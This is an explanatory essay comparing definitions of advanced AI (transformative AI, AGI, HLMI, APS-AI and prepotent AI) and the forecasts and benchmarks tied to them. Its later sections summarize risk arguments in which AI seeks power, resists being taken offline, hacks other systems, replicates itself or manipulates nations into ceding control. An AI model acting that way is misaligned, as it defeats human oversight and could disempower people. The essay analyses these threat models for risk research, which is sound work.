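# Transformative AI compared with AGI, high-level machine intelligence, APS-AI and prepotent AI

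## Transformative AI: a definition by effect

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or industry once did. The standard definition comes from Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to describe the kind of AI it was spending money on. Alternative terms include artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), APS-AI and prepotent AI. Writers on existential risk coined the last two for their own arguments. All these terms refer to powerful future AI, but not always to the same kind.

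The definition matters for forecasts and budgets. A forecast of "a 50 percent chance by 2040" means nothing until the forecaster says what is being predicted, and a funder who wants to prepare for advanced AI has to know which systems would count.

An impact-based definition identifies AI by the change it causes in the world, while a capability-based definition identifies it by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. If a program could do all the world's bookkeeping for less than bookkeepers cost, but every country banned it, it would count as important under a capability-based definition but not under an impact-based one. Theifference is between feasibility (machines could do the task) and adoption (people use them for it). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish further between technical capability, deployment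 and societal transformation, and they attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to forecasters predicting different things.

TAI is the usual example of an impact-based definition, but it has always been defined partly by capability, and the main attempts to make the definition testable have made it depend more on capability.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, TAI is AI that "precipitates" a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions (the labels here are not Karnofsky's):

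- **Research.** AI systems are capable of doing, without human help, everything human scientists would need to do to develop some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the most significant driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs.** AI systems are capable of doing, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, or both.
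- **AI-centric technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core becomes the most significant driver of such a transition.

The jobs condition depends only on capability, so AI could meet it before anyone had lost a job. The research condition depends on both capability and effects. The AI has to be able to do the work alone, but it need not actually do so, and Karnofsky notes that human scientists might in practice work alongside it to go faster. The resulting technology, however, must have transformed the world, which people could establish only afterward. Only the condition about AI-centric technology depends entirely on effects.

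Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do most jobs but were banned worldwide, it would meet the detailed definition but not the rough one. Conversely, AI might make human researchers ten times as productive but be unable to do one necessary part of their work, such as choosing which questions are worth asking. If those researchers then invented an energy source that remade civilization, the AI would plausibly meet the rough definition. It would not meet the detailed one, because it could not have done the research alone, it could not do most jobs, and the technology that changed the world was an energy source rather than AI.

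Karnofsky thinks anything that meets the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one. AI able to do most of the work people did in 2016 would probably be far better than people at some of it, and AI able to run a whole research program would probably speed research up a great deal. A reader can accept the definition while doubting these predictions.

Readers also tend to underestimate the size of the change. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other, including those around the Black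 Death, the two world wars and the Scientific Revolution. (The smaller change around the Scientific Revolution is slightly at odds with Karnofsky's suggestion that AI might qualify by speeding up science on the scale of that revolution.) Muehlhauser also notes that a forecast of TAI by some year need not mean that people will have lived through the transformation by then, only that it will be more or less locked in.

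### Why a funder would want this definition

Karnofsky's case for the concept starts from how a funder chooses causes. One of Open Philanthropy's main criteria was importance, meaning how many people a cause affects and how deeply. It also practiced "hits-based giving", backing long shots with very large payoffs, so it looked for the most extreme scenario in each cause. In American policy, the biggest scenarios it had discussed were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky thought it right to go further and ask whether it could match the most significant developments in history. That question doesn't depend on whether a machine would be conscious or think the way people do, and the definition leaves both out.

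The other reason to define transformative AI by its effect is that AI could have an effect of that size in many ways. It might outperform people across a wide range of jobs and transform the economy directly. Or it might be good at one or two sciences and bring another transformative technology forward by decades, while remaining very bad at most of what people do.

That is why Karnofsky preferred TAI to three older terms. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest. AGI, as Wikipedia then defined it, is a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. HLMI then meant AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (later surveys of AI researchers used a much stricter definition). Anything that fits one of these definitions would probably meet the jobs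 condition, so Karnofsky calls TAI "for the most part" the less restrictive term. He needs the qualifier because none of the three older definitions mentions cost, and an AGI that cost more to run than the people it could replace would fail the jobs condition.

AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could be transformative without being an AGI. So could AI that speeds up a few very important fields but is weak elsewhere. A major advance in surveillance might also count, though Karnofsky says that would depend on how it played out. He wanted the term to include such cases because their risks and benefits could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because his forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years relied on there being many paths to it.

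This argument is good for a funder deciding what to care about. It is weaker for someone explaining how AI might do harm because, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later objected, transformation is a result rather than a cause. It does not help a forecaster determine whether transformative AI has arrived yet.

### How much change is enough?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, share Karnofsky's preference for TAI over AGI, but complain that nobody has defined it clearly. They collect four definitions and find all of them ambiguous. One, from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, refers to AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but does not specify what counts as radical. They consider Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution more specific, but still find it unclear what a comparable change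 would look like. Consultants and governments were already saying that AI was "transforming" business and daily life, but they were referring to much smaller changes.

World output grew by a much larger factor between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, so computers may already meet the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly answer this objection by using "industrial revolution" for the entire shift to self-sustaining growth, not just the decades of steam and coal. The growth since 1940 is then part of the industrial revolution rather than a separate change comparable to it. But they also point out that no single technology clearly caused a change of that size on its own. Past revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors, which makes it hard to say when AI has "precipitated" one.

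Their remedy is to split the term. Transformative change of every kind, they propose, is practically irreversible: no motivated group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Beyond that, changes vary in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and in extremity (how large they are). This gives three levels:

| Level | What the AI has the potential to cause | Historical comparison |
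|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | All of that, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

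The scheme is useful for sorting claims. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI surveillance or drone swarms could plausibly be narrowly transformative with no further technical advance, which is a very different claim from predicting a new industrial revolution. The terms can also confuse readers, because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their *radically* transformative AI, while their unqualified "transformative" is much weaker.

 

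Applying the levels still requires someone to judge when a change in the measures is radical, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that claims about which developments lead to which level are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain". They also define every level by *potential* impact, because nobody can be certain of a system's effects in advance. People can therefore classify a system before its effects arrive, but they have to argue about what those effects would be.

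### Attempts at a test

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report in 2020 on when TAI might arrive. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, she uses the term to mean AI that drives gross world product, the total output of the world economy, to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 20 percent it doubles in just under four years, and at 30 percent in about two years and eight months.

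Statisticians already measure this growth rate, but Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, and they might not. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra allows that developers might instead direct their systems toward military advantage, in which case the full growth might never appear. Because of this assumption, whether TAI exists does not depend on how people happen to use the software, but growth figures alone cannot show whether it exists. If growth stays at 3 percent, people can still disagree about whether the AI is too weak or its owners are using it for something else.

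The growth test also excludes cases that Karnofsky deliberately included. For example, surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent could transform the world without speeding up economic growth.

A growth rate also doesn't describe the AI itself. When the interviewer on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) raised this, Cotra replied that defining TAI by growth helps to isolate what funders care about, but that for concrete strategy she and her colleagues were picturing one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough tasks to speed growth up that much. Her forecast rests on the computation needed to train such a model, which she estimated by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* suggests that she would probably have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition of TAI. That seems right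 for the 2020 report, but when Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reason was a lower bar for TAI.

Karnofsky later moved toward a definition based on capability. His 2021 *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA could be one system or many working together, and it need not be an AGI, a term he wanted to avoid because of its "unnecessary baggage".

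PASTA is close to the 2016 research condition, without the requirement that some resulting technology transform the world. People could therefore recognize PASTA before the transformation, when a warning is useful. Because the definition no longer includes the transformation, Karnofsky has to argue that PASTA would cause it. He argues that innovation currently depends on human minds, which are scarce and grow slowly in number. PASTA systems could copy themselves, and some of their ideas would be for making more and better PASTA systems, which would have further ideas. If this feedback loop takes hold, progress becomes explosive.

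It might not close quickly. Slow experiments or scarce materials could limit the pace once thinking was abundant, and automation could advance gradually over decades. The word "all" also makes the definition strict. AI that did everything in a laboratory except one indispensable step would fall short of PASTA but might still change a great deal.

In a podcast interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called AGI "a loaded term" and said he preferred transformative AI. To measure it, he borrowed the economic Turing test. An employer takes on an agent for a month or three months in a particular job, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would apply this test to a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and say that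 TAI has arrived when AI passes for about half of "money-weighted" jobs. He adds that the exact threshold doesn't matter much.

Weighting jobs by wages can change the result. In an economy of eight clerks who earn $25,000 each and two surgeons who earn $150,000 each, the surgeons receive 60 percent of the wages. AI that could replace only the surgeons would therefore pass Mann's test, even though it could not do 80 percent of the jobs. AI that could replace only the clerks would fail that test but meet Karnofsky's jobs condition, which accepts either most jobs or more than half of wages.

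Mann's test has the advantage that it could be run in practice, one occupation at a time. It suits desk work best, since an employer would notice if a manual worker were a robot. Although Mann says he likes the term because it concerns whether AI is "causing transformation in society and the economy", passing the test shows only that employers would hire the machine, and he expects institutions to change slowly after that. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) links the test to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is also based on economically valuable work. The podcast's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, describes the test as a way of knowing when AGI is here.

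Some economists define the term entirely by capability. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider systems that can automate essentially all work, a far higher bar than Mann's half, and then work out the effects on growth and wages. They find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically and lower labor's share of income. Under Cotra's definition, the growth result could not be a finding, because AI that failed to raise growth would not count as transformative.

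## AGI and high-level machine intelligence: definitions by ability

A large part of the case for defining advanced AI by ability is that it leaves AI's effect on the world open to investigation. Trammell and Korinek, for example, could discover that full automation would speed up growth because their definition did not include growth.

A definition by ability can also be checked sooner than one by effects. A developer can test a model on thousands of tasks before releasing it, whereas effects can take decades to appear. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though they add that software can spread much faster. Test results also don't depend on laws or markets, so laboratories in different countries can run the same test and compare results.

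Developers rely on being able to test a model's abilities before release when they set safety thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks that call for stronger precautions once a model shows specific dangerous abilities. One such ability in Anthropic's framework is doing AI research autonomously. If a company could check a threshold only after release, the precautions would come too late. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that the broad, real-world abilities of greatest concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory.

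### What the AGI definitions disagree about

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on technology and international security. Almost nobody noticed the term, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same term to a group of researchers who needed a book title.

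METR, which evaluates AI models, quotes Gubrud's definition of AGI in its briefing *AGI*. He defines AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

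In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The lowest, "Emerging", means matching an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming every skilled person. METR's working definition is AI that automates nearly all non-physical work at an expert's level, even complicated projects that last months. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult.

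| Definition | Tasks | Whom the AI must match | Physical work | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Nearly any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | "The human brain" | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", whom it must outperform | Not excluded | Required |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult | Excluded | On a separate scale |
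| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | Experts | Excluded | Implied by months-long projects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains of mental ability | A well-educated adult | Excluded | Not required |

None of the five definitions limits cost, so a machine that used a power station's output to do one clerk's job could still qualify. Definitions that leave out physical work exclude most of what nurses, plumbers and farm workers do.

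Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Even Google DeepMind's researchers differ on which humans to compare AI with. Google DeepMind's levels use skilled people, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe the "Competent" level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The two versions are far apart for specialist work such as reading X-rays, which the median radiologist can do but the median human cannot.

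### Turning AGI into a score

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to making AGI measurable. They take ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by giving people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 percent of the total score. People grade the AI by hand on specified tasks in each domain, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

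| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
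| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the thirty points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired if the missing 10 percent was memory. They therefore recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total. They also concede that weighting the domains equally is only one reasonable choice.

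The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Many graduates could not answer the sample questions about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so many people who clearly have general intelligence would fall short of it.

A harder problem is whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behavior on matching practical tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The paper also reports Krakauer's finding that a single underlying factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models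 on four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64 percent once reasoning models arrived. If models' abilities are becoming less correlated, one number describes them less well than it used to.

Definitions by ability also raise the question of which tools a system may use. Developers make up for a model's poor memory by giving it very long documents to work from, and for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. An employer might reply that human staff use notebooks and search engines too.

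The software used to run a test can greatly change the result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

Nobody appears to have published scores on the ten domains for 2026 models. In August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used figures from their original table. The 57 percent figure describes a 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones.

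### The two meanings of HLMI

Surveys of AI experts have used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in two very different senses. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, meant AI that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror.

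In an economy with 100 professions of 100 tasks each, an AI that could do 60 of the professions as well as a typical worker, but at twice the cost, would be HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition. To meet Grace and colleagues' definition, it would have to beat human workers on both quality and price at every one of the 10,000 tasks. Karnofsky thought that HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense would probably count as transformative AI. HLMI in Grace and colleagues' sense would almost automatically meet his jobs condition.

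Grace and colleagues also asked when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be feasible. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when this is true of every occupation. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, achieving HLMI should mean achieving FAOL, or nearly achieving it, yet respondents expected FAOL decades later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that people answering the FAOL question had first thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

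These differences are easy to miss. In their chapter on forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues pair Müller and Bostrom's wording with the dates from Grace and colleagues' survey, so a reader of the chapter alone would think that researchers had been forecasting a much easier milestone. Their summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, but it wrongly states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which survey respondents were told to disregard.

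### Objections to "human-level" and "every task"

The term "human-level" is hard to apply to a system with uneven abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which covers office workflows. An average of the two scores would not describe its ability in either area. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, because its weakest abilities will be the last to reach human level.

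One way to define AGI is to set a minimum for each ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems and a sample of people on ten mental faculties, then checking, for instance, whether a system beats the median person on all ten. Under that test, strength in mathematics could not make up for a poor memory. The human standard can also rise, because people become more capable with better tools. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AGI with individual people as they are today.

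Requiring a minimum level of ability on every task has its own drawback, which is most obvious in Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI. If machines did everything better and more cheaply except fold laundry, HLMI would not have arrived, though the economy might be unrecognizable. Requiring only "most tasks" avoids this, but then someone has to decide how to count tasks and whether they all matter equally. The strict version is useful for some questions, such as whether human labor will keep any economic value. The answer depends on the leftover tasks, and a task that only people can do might delay the work that depends on it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks more effectively and affordably, including physical ones.

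AI can also matter a great deal before it is general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack power grids, or carry out the whole process of AI research without people. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the best-known problems in mathematics. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof and Astra formalized and verified it. The result was clearly important whether or not either model was an AGI. This is an objection to waiting for *general* ability, but AI can still be defined by specific abilities such as pathogen design. Companies already test for dangerous abilities one at a time under their safety frameworks.

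### Profit and growth as tests of AGI

Some definitions of AGI depend on its effects. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because, as Fletcher and Khan explain, the companies' agreement did not entitle Microsoft to benefit from AGI. They suggest that such a threshold could reward the companies for delay and for keeping the definition vague.

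The test seems to have lost its legal purpose since then. According to Huxiu, a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger in the contract, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a sign of generality. They note that the iPhone has made billions, though nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Conversely, several companies with equally general systems might make little profit if they competed on price.

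In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a different economic test, summarized by METR as world GDP growth of 10 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years. Nadella was talking about AGI, but his test is the same kind as Cotra's for transformative AI. Both depend on adoption, and Nadella's growth threshold is at most half of Cotra's.

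### Who says AGI has arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and presented it as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

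Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) finds that Astra meets the first stage of a four-stage definition of AGI. The consulting firm had published the definition 13 months earlier, before it knew the result. The first stage is undemanding. On collaboration, for example, it requires only that a system clarify its goals through back-and-forth with the user. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, her example was that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers, which is strong evidence of coding ability but much weaker evidence of generality.

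Others disagree. Genewein and colleagues, writing after the Navier–Stokes result, call current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it learned efficiently as well as finishing the tasks. Yet ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that independent researchers think Astra's scores owe a lot to heavy prompt optimization.

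People with different definitions of AGI could disagree about any system, however capable, so Huxiu is wrong to treat the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that models were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns. It could not be settled under economic definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, because that would require evidence that AI could actually replace workers.

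Astra's status is clearer under METR's definition, which calls for expert work on projects that last months. The model did not meet that standard, at least as of September. Huxiu reports that it could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 percent success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate.

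## APS-AI and prepotent AI: definitions made for risk arguments

A machine could do every job in the economy without having goals beyond its current task, so knowing that a system is an AGI or HLMI doesn't settle whether it might try to take power from people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined "APS" systems as the kind that might try. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger defined "prepotent" AI as AI whose effects people could not stop, whether or not it has goals.

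### What makes a system APS

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires all three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
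- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to advance some objective. Several programs can qualify as an agentic planner together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its strategy with four programs. One proposes plans, one predicts earnings, one predicts what human judges would consider legal and ethical, and one breaks the plan into tasks. Together they plan as a chief executive would, though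 none of the four has the objective of raising the company's earnings.

Capability makes power-seeking dangerous, because a system that sought power but was bad at everything could do little harm. Planning and strategic awareness make power-seeking likely. A system that plans and understands its situation has a reason to seek money, computing power and continued operation, because these help with almost any objective. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

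Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to gain anything. It would be a much worse threat if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

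Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false of some systems. Training might produce planners that never consider seizing power, much as most people rarely consider murder when they make plans. He thinks this would be a "delicate dance", since the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore that. He also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

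### Why Carlsmith did not start from TAI

An AI that disempowered all of humanity would certainly be transformative, but Carlsmith objects that this transformation is what he is trying to forecast: "it's the result, not the cause". An argument about how a catastrophe might happen has to start from properties the system has beforehand. A growth threshold like Cotra's doesn't help, since people could lose control of the world without the economy growing at any particular rate.

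This is a good objection to Karnofsky's rough definition, the one Carlsmith quotes, but it is weaker against the detailed definition, which names abilities. AI could meet the detailed definition's jobs condition before it had changed anything, so the arrival of such AI could be the first step in a causal argument. Carlsmith could still reply that being able to do most jobs doesn't make a system a planner that understands power, which his argument requires.

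Carlsmith also didn't want to require AGI or superintelligence, because a system might be dangerous with only a few strong abilities. He deliberately chose a low threshold, "erring on the side of 'necessary' rather than 'sufficient' for riskiness". Some APS systems would therefore pose little threat, perhaps even in large numbers. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts there is one. His own is strictly neither, since he allows that systems short of APS might seek power too. If he had to be more precise, he would choose something close to HLMI in Grace and colleagues' sense, but he thinks the danger could arise before machines were that capable.

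### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
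| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reports the result as about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but left the six original numbers in the report. He calls those numbers unstable. The overall estimate ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do fatal damage without seeking power, so it isn't an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

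Carlsmith says readers can use a different milestone for the first premise. If they do, they can't keep his other five numbers, because each is an estimate about a world with APS systems. Suppose a reader replaces his 65 percent with a 50 percent chance that HLMI arrives by 2070. With the other numbers unchanged, the total falls to 4.0 percent. But HLMI beats people at every task, while an APS system may beat them at only a few, so the reader might well think HLMI would be more likely to succeed if it sought power. Raising premise 5 from 40 to 60 percent brings the total to 5.9 percent, which is higher than Carlsmith's.

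The premise about incentives would change as well. Carlsmith's 20 percent doubt about this premise comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful. Hardly anyone would doubt that there are incentives to build machines that do everything better and more cheaply. But those machines might be a large collection of specialized programs that don't plan, so the doubt about planning would have to be counted in another premise, probably premise 4.

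TAI fits even less well. Under the rough definition, premise 1 would be true only if AI had already transformed the world. AI could do that by disempowering everyone, so the catastrophe itself could make the premise true.

Carlsmith's appendix shows how sensitive the later probabilities are to the premise about incentives. In a three-premise version of the argument that omits it, he lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40 to 35 percent, because a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives.

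### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be unstoppable, meaning that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if they all agreed that they should. Changing the form of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it, so people might still have some influence over a prepotent AI.

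The clause about agreement makes the definition narrower than it may look. If people could end the transformation by all agreeing to switch some machines off, those machines are not prepotent, even if in practice people would not agree in time.

Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might make an AI prepotent:

- **Technological autonomy** means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. A system like that might expand its industry in ways people could not resist, or build other systems that were prepotent.
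- **Replication speed** means copying itself and using up resources too quickly for civilization to intervene.
- **Social acumen** means being able to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

Any one of these might be enough to cause prepotence, and none requires human-level ability across the board. But they are not part of the definition. Critch and Krueger define prepotence by effect rather than by capability, even though people often discuss it alongside AGI and superintelligence.

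A developer who wants to know whether a system is prepotent therefore has to predict what would happen to the world after its release. Critch and Krueger list failure to recognize prepotence as a separate risk and call for a rigorous scientific theory of how to detect it. Prepotence also depends on humanity's ability to stop the system, so the same software could become prepotent if a war weakened humanity enough.

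Carlsmith's objection to TAI applies even more strongly to prepotent AI. Anyone who begins an argument with an AI nobody can stop has already assumed much of what his fourth and fifth premises are meant to establish. This matters less for Critch and Krueger, who wanted to organize technical research on preventing extinction. They say their primary goal was not to argue that such a catastrophe is likely.

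### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI, which they say roughly corresponds to the impact condition. They call prepotent AI *unsurvivable*, or misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), if its deployment would create conditions in which the human species could not survive.

People might still be able to reverse the change that follows the deployment of a transformative AI. Once a prepotent AI is deployed, they can at best redirect the change, and once an unsurvivable AI is deployed, they can no longer prevent human extinction. One system could become each of these in turn while in use.

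The nesting holds only if "transformative" covers what a technology *would* do if deployed. An undeployed prepotent system has not yet precipitated a transition, so it would not meet Karnofsky's rough definition as he worded it.

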